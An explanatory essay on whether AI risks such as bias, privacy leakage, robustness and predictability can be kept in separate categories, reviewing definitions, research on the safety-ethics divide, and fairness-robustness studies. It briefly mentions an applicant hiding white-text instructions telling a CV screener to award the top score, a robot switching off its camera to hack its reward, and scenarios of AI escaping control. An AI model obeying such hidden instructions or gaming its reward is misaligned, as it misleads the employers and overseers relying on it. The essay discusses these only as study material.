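# Can AI risks be kept in separate categories? Overlap between bias, privacy, robustness and predictability

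## What do bias, privacy, robustness and predictability mean, and when are risks separable?

People who study or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often sort its risks into two categories. Near-term harms are those that deployed systems already cause, chiefly bias against some groups of people and violations of privacy. Safety concerns are about whether a system behaves as its makers intended, chiefly its robustness (whether it keeps working when conditions change) and its predictability (whether anyone can tell beforehand when it will fail). A single event can fall into both categories, because the first is defined by harm that people suffer now and the second by whether a system works. A self-driving car that crashes in fog is an example, and *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) lists self-driving car accidents alongside data privacy and algorithmic bias among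 the usual examples of near-term issues.

An organisation can turn this loose sorting into a fixed division, a rule that always puts each risk in one group with its own staff, tests and procedures. For example, a company might send every complaint about bias or privacy to a legal office and every question of robustness or predictability to its engineers, and neither side would look at the other's work. Whether that makes sense depends on whether the risks are separable, and "separable" can mean several different things.

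### Four risks in one hiring system

Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen job applicants. The system reads each CV, scores it, and either passes it to a recruiter or rejects it. The developer trained it on the company's old applications and managers' decisions about them. Applicants can also ask it questions in a chat window.

Bias is systematically worse treatment or worse results for some group of people, for example when a hiring system gives women lower scores than men with the same qualifications. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes systemic bias, computational and statistical bias, and human-cognitive bias, all of which can occur without prejudice. In hiring, systemic bias could be a company's long-standing habit of recruiting through a few universities, which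 is then reflected in the training data. Computational and statistical bias could come from a shortage of older applicants in that data, and human-cognitive bias could be a recruiter's readiness to trust a score because a computer produced it. NIST also warns that a system with little bias may still be unfair. If a blind applicant cannot use the application form, she never gets a score, so comparing applicants' scores would not reveal that she was excluded.

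Privacy leakage occurs when a system discloses information about people that should have stayed private. For example, an applicant asks the chat window about salaries and receives a former applicant's name and home address. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how repairing a language model to reduce one risk affects others, uses privacy in this narrow sense. It covers both personal information that a model repeats by accident and information that somebody extracts with crafted questions.

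NIST uses a much broader notion of privacy, which includes freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, and people's say over what others learn about them. Under this notion, the company can violate privacy with a system that works perfectly. Suppose it gathers applicants' social media posts without asking, and the model never repeats any of them. The collection itself violates privacy, and fixing bugs in the system would not change that. Whether privacy overlaps with safety is therefore a separate question for leakage and for collection, and the answer for leakage may not apply to collection. Inference complicates this further, because a system might work out from a gap in a CV that the applicant had been ill. If it reports this to the recruiter, it discloses something private that no document contained.

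Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when inputs or conditions differ from those in training. A hiring system lacks robustness if it judges typed CVs well but starts rejecting good applicants when the company begins to accept scanned ones. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) distinguishes non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes without malicious intent, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate changes meant to mislead a model. The scanned CVs are an example of the first kind of change. An example of the second is an applicant hiding white text on a white page that instructs the system to award the top score. Both kinds can involve distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use.

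Testers can check robustness to chance changes with a sample of the new conditions, but to check robustness to attacks they have to search for the worst input. Different research communities study the two, and *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) notes that their understandings of the word "robustness" overlap only a little. So a finding that links bias to hidden-text attacks would not show whether bias is also linked to scanned pages.

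Definitions also differ on whether a robust system has to perform well. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) counts only steadiness, so a model that does equally badly in training and testing is robust. A measure from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, works the same way, dividing accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and capping the result at 1. If the screening system correctly assesses 90% of typed CVs and 72% of scanned ones, its robustness is 72/90, or 0.8. A system that correctly assesses only 55% of each scores 1. NIST adds that a robust system should behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings. Adopting that definition makes harm to people part of what a safety concern means, before anyone has collected evidence about overlap.

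### Consistency and predictability

Predictability is how well users, developers or the system itself can forecast what it will do and when it will fail. For example, the company knows that the system misjudges applicants with long career breaks, so it sends those CVs to a person. Predictability is easy to confuse with consistency, which means giving the same answer each time to the same input.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the system's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks. Two CV-screening systems could both be right 60% of the time. If the first always judges the same 60% of CVs correctly and always misjudges the rest, every CV has a *p* of 1 or 0 and the system scores 1. If the second has a 60% chance of being right about any CV on any run, it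 scores (0.2)², or 0.04. Although the systems are equally accurate, an engineer can study the first system's mistakes and add safeguards against them, whereas the second might pass an applicant on one run and reject the same applicant on the next.

Consistency makes an AI system easier to predict but does not guarantee that people can predict it. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate indicators such as a system's performance and safety, and illustrates it with a model that sends each customer complaint to one of five departments. One version sends every complaint to the fourth department, where 15% of complaints belong. Its behaviour never varies, but to foresee its errors somebody must know which complaints belong there, and the example assumes that no forecaster can always know that.

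Zhou and colleagues put the constant version's predictability at 0.70, against 0.20 for a version that picks departments at random. They define predictability as the best forecaster's accuracy in saying whether the system will be right, and by that definition both figures look too low. A forecaster who always says "wrong" would be correct in 85% of cases for the constant version and 80% for the random one. Even after this correction, a perfectly consistent system can make errors that are partly unforeseeable. A version that always picks a wrong department is useless but perfectly predictable.

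The same is true of a screening system that rejects every applicant. Everyone knows what it will decide, but the company does not know in advance which applicants are good, so it cannot predict which rejections will be mistakes.

Predictability also depends on who is forecasting and what information they have. Zhou and colleagues allow for forecasts by humans, separate prediction models, and the system itself. Rabanser and colleagues ask the system to rate its confidence after each task, then check those ratings for calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how well confidence matches results, so a well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence. Discrimination is whether correct decisions get higher confidence than wrong ones. If the screening system gives every decision 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, it has excellent calibration but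 no discrimination, so its ratings can't help a recruiter with time to check fifty CVs choose which fifty to check. Even a system that its developer can predict very well may be unpredictable to an applicant, who sees only a rejection.

### Four ways of being separable

Risks are **separable in definition** when each case belongs to only one category and we can tell which. A leaked address is clearly a privacy problem, and a lower score for women is clearly bias. But a system might score applicants who trained abroad too low because their CVs follow a layout that was rare in the training data. This is both bias, because a group gets worse results, and a failure of robustness, because performance drops on unfamiliar inputs.

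Separate names and careful scoping do not settle cases where risks overlap. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition of an international standard, has separate clauses for robustness, predictability, and bias and fairness, but places all three under the heading of trustworthiness. Rabanser and colleagues place privacy outside the scope of their reliability measures, but their measure of whether a system respects its constraints gives exposure of personal data as an example of a violation. Questions about defining these risks separately include whether bias can be a failure of robustness, whether unpredictability is itself a harm to the people affected, and how incident records and laws classify a case that fits two categories.

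Risks are **separable in cause** when they arise from different faults in the system or its data. Risks with clearly distinct definitions can still share a cause. Suppose the training data contains only four applicants over sixty, and the model memorises them, meaning that its behaviour comes to depend on those individual records. The chat window gives out one of their addresses, which is a privacy leak. The scoring part scores every new applicant over sixty by resemblance to the same four people, and many of those scores are wrong, which is bias. Both problems come from the memorised records. Research on how bias and privacy leakage relate to robustness is mainly relevant to this sense of separability, because it looks for faults that the risks share.

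Risks are **separable in measurement** when a system's score on one risk doesn't help predict its score on another. Suppose the company tests screening systems from twenty vendors. Careless vendors might sell systems that are biased, because they never looked at the old hiring decisions in the data, and fragile, because they bought a cheap text scanner. These faults are unrelated, but a bad result on the bias test would still be a reason to expect a bad result on the robustness test. The risks would then be separable in cause but not in measurement. The reverse can happen when a shared fault affects each score so little that the scores show no relation.

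Risks are **separable in remedy** when reducing one leaves the others unchanged. In the case of the four older applicants, the developer could stop the leak by adding random noise during training, which limits how much any single record shapes the model. But because the data include so few people over sixty, the noise may also obscure what the model had learned about that group and make its scores for them less accurate. NIST notes more generally that when data are sparse, privacy-enhancing techniques can reduce accuracy, which can affect fairness. The developer could instead filter addresses out of the chat window's replies. This would reduce leakage without changing the scores, even though the leak and the bias would still share a cause.

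Whether two risks are separable in remedy depends on the repair, so a claim that they are separable in this sense has to specify the repair. The kind of separability that a fixed division needs also depends on how the division is used. A desk that forwards complaints to the right office needs the risks to be separable in definition, even if they share a cause. Two engineering teams that retrain the same model without consulting each other need separability in remedy, and clear definitions alone are not enough. Experiments that reduce one risk in a classifier or a language model and then measure the others test separability in remedy. Comparisons across several language models can also test separability in measurement.

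### A model's risks as a list of numbers

Meng and colleagues give the idea of separability in remedy a simple formal shape. Write the risks of a model *M* as a list,

R(M) = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ),

where each number stands for the model's vulnerability to one risk and a higher number is worse. A defence *d* is a change to a model or its training meant to reduce one named risk, the target risk *t*. It turns *M* into a new model, M_d, with a new list R(M_d). Most evaluations look only at whether r_t has gone down. The cross-effect of the defence on some other risk *j* is the change from r_j(M) to r_j(M_d), and the risks are separable in remedy, for that defence on that model, when the target number moves and every other number stays put.

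In an invented example, the screening system's list of bias, privacy leakage, lack of robustness and lack of predictability starts at (0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25). The developer adds noise in training to reduce leakage, and the list becomes (0.36, 0.04, 0.20, 0.25). The defence worked, since leakage fell by 0.06, but it also had a cross-effect on bias, which rose by 0.06, or 20% of its starting value. Meng and colleagues express cross-effects as relative changes because the underlying scores have different scales. They also consider the absolute changes, since a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 is an increase of 200% but may matter very little.

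Cross-effects can be good or bad, and they may go in only one direction. If a privacy defence worsens bias, we still can't infer how a bias defence would affect privacy. The definition of a defence excludes the address filter, which changes neither the model nor its training. Meng and colleagues exclude such filters to study how changes inside a model alter the relations between its risks. Their approach suits that question, but it can make risks look more entangled than they are for a company that can use a filter.

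Privacy has no single obvious measure, and Meng and colleagues use three: how far a model's judgements about privacy differ from people's, how often it goes along with requests for private information, and how often an attacker can extract real email addresses from it. A defence might improve one of these and worsen another, so a finding of "no cross-effect on privacy" depends on which measure the tester chose. Failing to detect a change also does not show that nothing changed, especially after only a few runs. Some risks are not measured at all, and in its guidance NIST tells organisations to document those they will not or cannot measure. The unrequested collection of applicants' social media posts may well be one of these, in which case tests could not show a defence making it better or worse.

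## Where did the division come from, and how far do researchers keep to it?

AI safety research began with people such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that a future machine far more intelligent than humans would escape human control. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a list of five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) then turned these worries into a technical field. Amodei, Olah and colleagues drew up the list by asking how accidents happen. They define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design of a real AI system, and they illustrate the possibilities with a robot that cleans an office.

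The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If it is rewarded only for moving a box, it may knock over a vase in its way (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera (reward hacking). The designer may instead know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough (a problem of scalable oversight). For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to approve every item. Even with the right objective, learning can go wrong. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on factory floors (a lack of robustness to distribution shift).

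Privacy and fairness are not among the five. Amodei and colleagues say in their introduction that they strongly support work on both but will discuss "another class of problem". Near the end they list privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics, and add that many of these overlap with accidents. They were limiting the scope of one paper and did not claim that the topics were unrelated.

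Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident covers many cases of bias. They name bad training data as one cause, so if a hiring system learns from badly chosen old applications to give women lower scores, that is an accident, provided nobody intended it. They also propose building a speech recogniser whose confidence stays accurate on noisy and accented speech, because recognisers trained on clean recordings do badly on both and are usually confident in their mistakes. This experiment is relevant to both robustness and bias, since an unfamiliar accent is a distribution shift, and a recogniser that handles it badly gives people a worse service because of where they grew up.

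Amodei and colleagues also tie robustness to predictability. They want a system under distribution shift to perform well most of the time and to detect when it is performing badly. They put attacks under "security", which they list as a related topic alongside privacy and fairness. Many researchers now treat robustness to attacks as a central safety concern, so the division has changed since 2016.

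### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Amodei and colleagues expected their work to help with both short-term and long-term risks, but much of the later argument was about which of the two to focus on. Seth Baum, whose 2018 article Prunkl and Whittlestone discuss, describes "presentists", who want to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want to focus on AI that might transform the world. Some presentists call the futurists' worries a distraction from real problems, and some futurists reply that the problems they worry about matter far more than any others.

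Prunkl and Whittlestone think that this vocabulary runs four questions together:

- capabilities: does the problem come from today's AI or from much more advanced AI?
- impacts: do the effects arrive soon or far in the future?
- certainty: do we understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- extremity: does the researcher care about effects of every size, or mainly about very large ones?

Each is a matter of degree, and people who mix them up can find themselves arguing about different questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI, arguing that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to succeed.

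Separating the four questions also makes it hard to put bias and privacy on one side and robustness on the other. Prunkl and Whittlestone's list of near-term issues includes self-driving car accidents, which, like biased hiring, involve existing technology, harm people now and are fairly well understood. A crash in fog is a robustness failure, and it is no more distant or speculative than a biased score. However, the two works they cite for self-driving car accidents are about ethics, such as how to program a car for a crash, and do not treat accidents as robustness failures.

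Bias and privacy problems can also have long-term impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms reinforce could make inequality permanent, and whether applications that need large amounts of data are changing what people expect to keep private. "Near-term" is an especially poor name for such cases. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make this complaint in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, along with a similar one about "safety". Using that word only for extinction risk implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people police stop.

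Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call it a mistake to see near-term and long-term issues as disconnected. They argue that today's policies and collaborations could shape long-term outcomes, and that people working on present problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of people working on long-term ones. These are good reasons for each group to read the other's work, but they would hold even if every risk were clearly defined and belonged to one category, because two fields can help each other without sharing a subject.

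### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects the two sets of issues more strongly, arguing that smaller harms could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. These harms would build up, weaken institutions and markets, and leave society so fragile that a shock brings about a collapse. People usually imagine AI causing an existential catastrophe in one decisive event. In Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material.

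She sets her illustration in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made it hard to know what is true, internet-connected household devices have exposed private data, constant surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms would have threatened civilisation on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe the news or one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

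Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 grew from a local outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic supports her claim about how fast trouble can spread, but it is weaker evidence for an irreversible collapse, because economies and supply chains recovered. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She accepts that the complexity is real and says regulators should monitor it, as financial regulators monitor risks to the whole banking system. She adds that researchers still have to build and test models of these feedbacks, so for now her scenario is a possibility with no estimated probability.

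If she is right, nobody can estimate existential risk from the decisive path alone, and she calls it unsound to strictly separate social from existential risks when making such estimates. But harms can contribute to the same disaster and still be different in kind, just as worn tyres and a drunk driver can cause the same crash. Her argument therefore gives forecasters a reason to consider both groups of risks together, but it doesn't settle whether a given case belongs to only one category.

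Kasirzadeh also divides the risks differently from Amodei and colleagues. Her social risks include discrimination and leaks of personal data, but she does not list robustness separately among them. She discusses it when explaining how problems spread, as other systems build on one AI system's errors and make them larger.

### Different people, methods and money

Some people defend the division by pointing to differences between AI ethics and alignment researchers. Bristow and colleagues reject the idea that the two groups are opposed camps, but they still find real differences. AI ethics grew out of the study of algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, has its roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory, and a close-knit community that wants to prevent human extinction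 now does much of the work. Ethics researchers tend to prioritize people who are already badly off, whereas alignment researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations. The two groups also disagree about how likely AI is to escape control.

Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers tend to look for failures by attacking the system and to attribute them to badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers look for failures with audits and attribute them to the society that produced the data. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that demands for "justice" are too vague to build into a model.

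These disputes became very public in 2023. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that it neglected the harm AI companies were already causing. That year the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns differed from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious".

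The differences are good evidence about research communities, but they don't settle how to classify a case. A statistician and a sociologist with different training and funding can both study why a speech recogniser fails for Scottish speakers. Bristow and colleagues add that the camps support many of the same regulations, and that members of each camp disagree with one another on questions such as whether open models are dangerous. Whether different training and funding justify dividing the work is a practical question, and the answer varies between organisations.

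### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to check each matching paper and remove those that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of its safety keywords by the total number of its safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 counts as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were pure safety, 45.9% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

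In this network, 83.1% of the ties between co-authors stay within one camp. The figure would be about 50% if the same authors had chosen partners without regard to camp. Chains of at most five co-author ties connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% if camp labels were assigned at random. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so part of the distance between the camps comes from how loosely ethics researchers are connected among themselves.

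Roytburg and Miller also claim that the connection between the camps depends on very few people. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of all links between the camps to 5% of papers. Their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The 5% of authors with the most ties lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains from one camp to the other, but the figure is still 86.4% when safety and ethics labels are assigned at random. Almost any network with a few very busy authors would show a similar concentration, so it is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

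The study leaves out journals, preprints and most authors with a single paper. Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of contact between fields, since a safety researcher may read fairness papers every week without ever writing one.

### Do the keywords create part of the separation?

Roytburg and Miller put "distributional shift", "AI robustness" and "unpredictable AI" on the safety list, and "data bias", "racial bias" and "data privacy" on the ethics list. Suppose a team trains a diagnostic system on patients in a large city and finds that it does worse for patients in villages. The same experiment counts as pure safety if the team describes the result in the abstract as distributional shift, as pure ethics if they describe it in terms of group fairness, and as mixed only if they use both vocabularies. Keyword counts can therefore show how often researchers use both sets of terms, but dividing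 the keywords this way already assumes that robustness and bias are separate subjects.

Another problem with the author labels is that co-authors get part of their labels from the same paper, so they will look alike even if they chose each other at random. For example, Ana may have written only about reward hacking and Ben only about racial bias before they write a paper together. If its abstract contains safety keywords, Ben is no longer a pure ethics author, and if it contains ethics keywords, Ana is no longer a pure safety author. Under these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never be co-authors. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it gives co-authors labels unrelated to their joint work.

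Any tie between the camps must then involve a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each of them to either safety or ethics. They report that 83.1% of all ties stay within a camp, as do 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties. These figures are consistent if 47% of all ties join two safety authors, 36% join two ethics authors and 17% join one of each, which leaves no ties for a third group. Roytburg and Miller therefore overstate their result when they describe the 83.1% as ties between people who work exclusively on one subject.

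They also built a network that links papers sharing an author. They labelled each paper from its own text, which avoids the problem of shared labels. In this network, 71.2% of links stay within a camp, compared with about 52% if links were random. So researchers do tend to stay on one side from paper to paper, but less strongly than the headline figure suggests. Of the links that touch a safety paper, only 46.5% lead to another safety paper. That is well above the roughly 25% expected by chance, but the same authors evidently publish on both sides quite often.

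### Who engages with the other field?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. The figures here are from the paper's latest revision. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned papers to ethics or safety by where they were published, not by keywords. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no such conference, so they collected 1,780 safety papers by extending an earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They collected both sets up to July 2025.

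They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two questions. Engagement is how seriously its authors discuss the other field's positions, and integration is how far they combine the concerns of both fields. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which produces four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 72 |
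| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 |

In radical confrontation, authors attack the other field's whole approach, for example by arguing that people who worry about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack. In compartmentalised coexistence, one group politely leaves alignment to the other and works on fairness, and nobody asks how the two are related. In critical bridging, authors discuss the disagreements openly and still work on a shared problem. Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the 3,536 papers whose full text Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could obtain.

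A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave the scores. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was not high, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when convinced, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The earlier figures are the better test of the model's reliability, because the model had influenced the later human scores.

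Only 100 of the 272 papers came from the disengaged group. If the model had misclassified just 3% of the whole group, about 100 papers would be missing from the rare modes, which contain only 163. More than 92% of papers would still be disengaged, so the overall picture would hold, but comparisons among the rare modes are much less reliable.

"Disengagement" is also a misleading word for much of what the model counted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. Most scientists write about their own problem without discussing how their discipline relates to its neighbours, as when a cardiologist doesn't mention cancer research. Without a comparison from other sciences, we can't tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

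Their result about robustness is more informative. Among disengaged papers, 20.19% deal with robustness, including to attacks. At that rate, about twelve of the 59 papers that bridge the fields would deal with it, but none do. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bridging papers deal much more often with moral questions, such as whose values an AI system should follow. However, a single author assigned these topics from titles and abstracts alone, with at most three per paper, so a discussion of robustness deep inside a bridging paper would not have counted.

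The two fields have technical problems in common, despite the absence of bridging papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list distribution shift among the topics that both study. Safety researchers ask how much performance drops when the data change, and ethics researchers ask whether fairness suffers. Even in disengaged papers, 17% of the topics in ethics work come from the list of safety topics, and 28% of the topics in safety work come from the ethics list. An ethics researcher can study how changing data harm one group of patients, use methods that a safety researcher would recognise, and still count as disengaged because she never mentions the other field. Most researchers keep to the division in the arguments they join and, less strictly, in their choice of co-authors. They keep to it less closely in what they study, and a subject such as distribution shift does not by definition belong to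 a single category.

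## When is bias a failure of robustness?

Safety and ethics researchers both study distribution shift, and their findings can be closely related. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that reads chest X-rays correctly for 96% of patients in group A and 76% of patients in group B. If 90% of its patients belong to group A, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 76, or 94%. At a second hospital, where each group makes up half the patients, the same system's overall accuracy is 86%. An auditor at the first hospital would find bias in the 20-point gap between the groups, and an engineer comparing the two hospitals would find a lack of robustness in the 8-point drop under distribution shift. The gap causes the drop, because the hospitals differ only in the share of patients from each group.

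If group B makes up a share π of the patients, overall accuracy is 96 − 20π per cent. Raising π from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 20 × 0.4 = 8 points. A change in the mix of patients can lower accuracy by at most 20 points, the gap between the groups, which happens when the system moves from a hospital that treats only group A to one that treats only group B. If the mix never changes, the robustness loss is zero, but patients in group B still get worse diagnoses. All this assumes that the system's accuracy within each group is the same at both hospitals, and a different scanner could easily change that.

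### How a misleading cue hurts one group

A gap like this can arise when a model relies on a misleading cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in most but not all training examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a clear example by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. The background usually matched the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

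Training adjusts a model to lower its average error over all the examples. Using the background lowers that average a lot, because the 56 exceptions are barely 1% of the examples. A large network can then memorise the exceptions one by one, so it makes no errors on the training images without having properly learned what a waterbird looks like. When it is shown a new waterbird on land, the background suggests the wrong answer and the memorised images are little help. An ordinary network that classified every training image correctly got 97.3% of new images right overall, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four groups (two kinds of bird on two backgrounds).

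Mislabelling a duck harms nobody, so this is a robustness failure without bias, but the same fault becomes bias when the groups are groups of people. Sagawa and colleagues also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Its accuracy was 94.8% overall but 41.1% in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender.

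In their third task, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In the training data, contradictions often contained words such as "never" and "nobody", so a model could do well by treating those words as signs of contradiction. Accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

### Training for the worst-served group

Sagawa and colleagues tried to repair all three models by changing what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the largest group loss:

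min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L_g is the average loss in group g. In the hospital example the error rates are 4% and 24%, so training would concentrate on group B until its losses were no longer the largest.

This objective can express fairness, by helping whichever group the model serves worst, or robustness, by preparing for the worst possible mix of groups. The two goals are equivalent because the average loss for any mix can't exceed the highest group loss, which is the loss for a mix made up entirely of the worst-served group.

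At first the new objective did little for two of the three models. A network that has memorised its training data has almost no loss in any group, which leaves nothing to reduce. On the hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then made memorisation harder, either with a strong penalty on large weights in the network or by stopping training early. Under ordinary training, the penalty made the bird model much worse for its worst group, whose accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the network could no longer memorise the exceptions and gave them up for the sake of the average. With the worst-group objective, the same penalty produced 84.6%. After a wider search for good settings, the results were:

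| Task | Average accuracy: ordinary training | Average accuracy: worst-group training | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy: worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

The 2019 models are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that one repair can both reduce a group gap and protect against a change in the mix of groups. The repair lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Giving rare groups more weight in ordinary training worked nearly as well on the two image tasks, but on the sentence pairs, accuracy for the worst group was 64.8%, slightly lower than without the extra weight. Such repairs can also affect a model's other risks, including privacy, as Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) describe in *SoK*.

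The method requires developers to choose the groups beforehand and to know which group each training example belongs to. It also does not aim for equality, so it ranks a model that is right for 96% of group A and 81% of group B above one that is right for 80% of each, despite the first model's 15-point gap. Anyone who defines bias by comparing groups may prefer the second model, even though it is less accurate for both.

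### A fairness rule that keeps risk steady

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, link fairness and robustness by making assumptions about what causes the data. They also use the example of chest X-rays, where a model estimates the probability of pneumonia and might use the patient's sex as a cue. Their fairness criterion, separation, requires the estimated probabilities to have the same distribution for men and women who have pneumonia, and likewise for men and women who don't. Their robustness criterion, risk invariance, requires the model's average loss to stay the same when the relation between sex and pneumonia changes, as it might from one hospital to another.

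If a model satisfies separation, its risk is invariant. To see why, let *y* be the true diagnosis, pneumonia or healthy, and let L(man, *y*) and L(woman, *y*) be the average losses for men and women with that diagnosis. The overall risk is

Σ_y P(y) × [ P(man | y) × L(man, y) + P(woman | y) × L(woman, y) ].

Separation makes the two losses in the brackets equal. If the average loss is 0.3 for both men and women with pneumonia, it is 0.3 for any mixture of them, so the mix no longer affects the result.

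The reverse is not always true. Risk invariance requires men and women with the same diagnosis to have equal average losses, but the model could still distribute its probabilities differently for each sex. Makar and D'Amour prove that the best risk-invariant model does satisfy separation, because it uses only the features of the image that the disease itself produces.

These results depend on several assumptions. Pneumonia and sex must both affect how the X-ray looks, and neither may cause the other, though they can be correlated in the data. Pneumonia must show up in features that sex doesn't alter and that a model can recover from the image. The overall share of patients with pneumonia must stay fixed. To train such a model, a developer needs data with every combination of sex and diagnosis that will occur in use. The proof that separation keeps risk steady relies mainly on one consequence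 of these assumptions, which is that X-rays of men with pneumonia look the same on average at every hospital, as do X-rays for each of the other three combinations of sex and diagnosis.

Makar and D'Amour also describe cases where the assumptions fail and the relation between fairness and robustness is different. In one, age changes how the disease appears, as with heart conditions that look very different in children's and adults' electrocardiograms. In another, a model predicts heart disease from environmental risk factors, so the inputs cause the disease rather than the other way round.

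The researchers tested their results on 21,232 X-ray studies, leaving out many healthy women so that women made up 90% of the pneumonia patients and men 90% of the healthy ones. About 79% of the women in the training data then had pneumonia, compared with fewer than 5% of the men, so sex was a strong predictor of the disease. An ordinary network did best on test data with the same mix as the training data, but quickly got worse when the researchers weakened or reversed the relation between sex and disease. Risk (average loss) changed less for models closer to separation, meaning that their predictions depended less on sex among patients with the same true diagnosis.

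The most successful method came from robustness research. It weights patients so that sex and disease are unrelated in the training data, then discourages the model from representing men and women differently. It did better on both fairness and robustness than a method that enforced separation directly. The direct method has to divide each batch of 64 images by diagnosis before comparing the sexes, which leaves very few images for each comparison. But Makar and D'Amour made all their test mixtures by resampling one dataset, which guaranteed their assumption that X-rays look the same everywhere. That assumption could fail across real hospitals with different machines.

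### Which quantity should stay stable?

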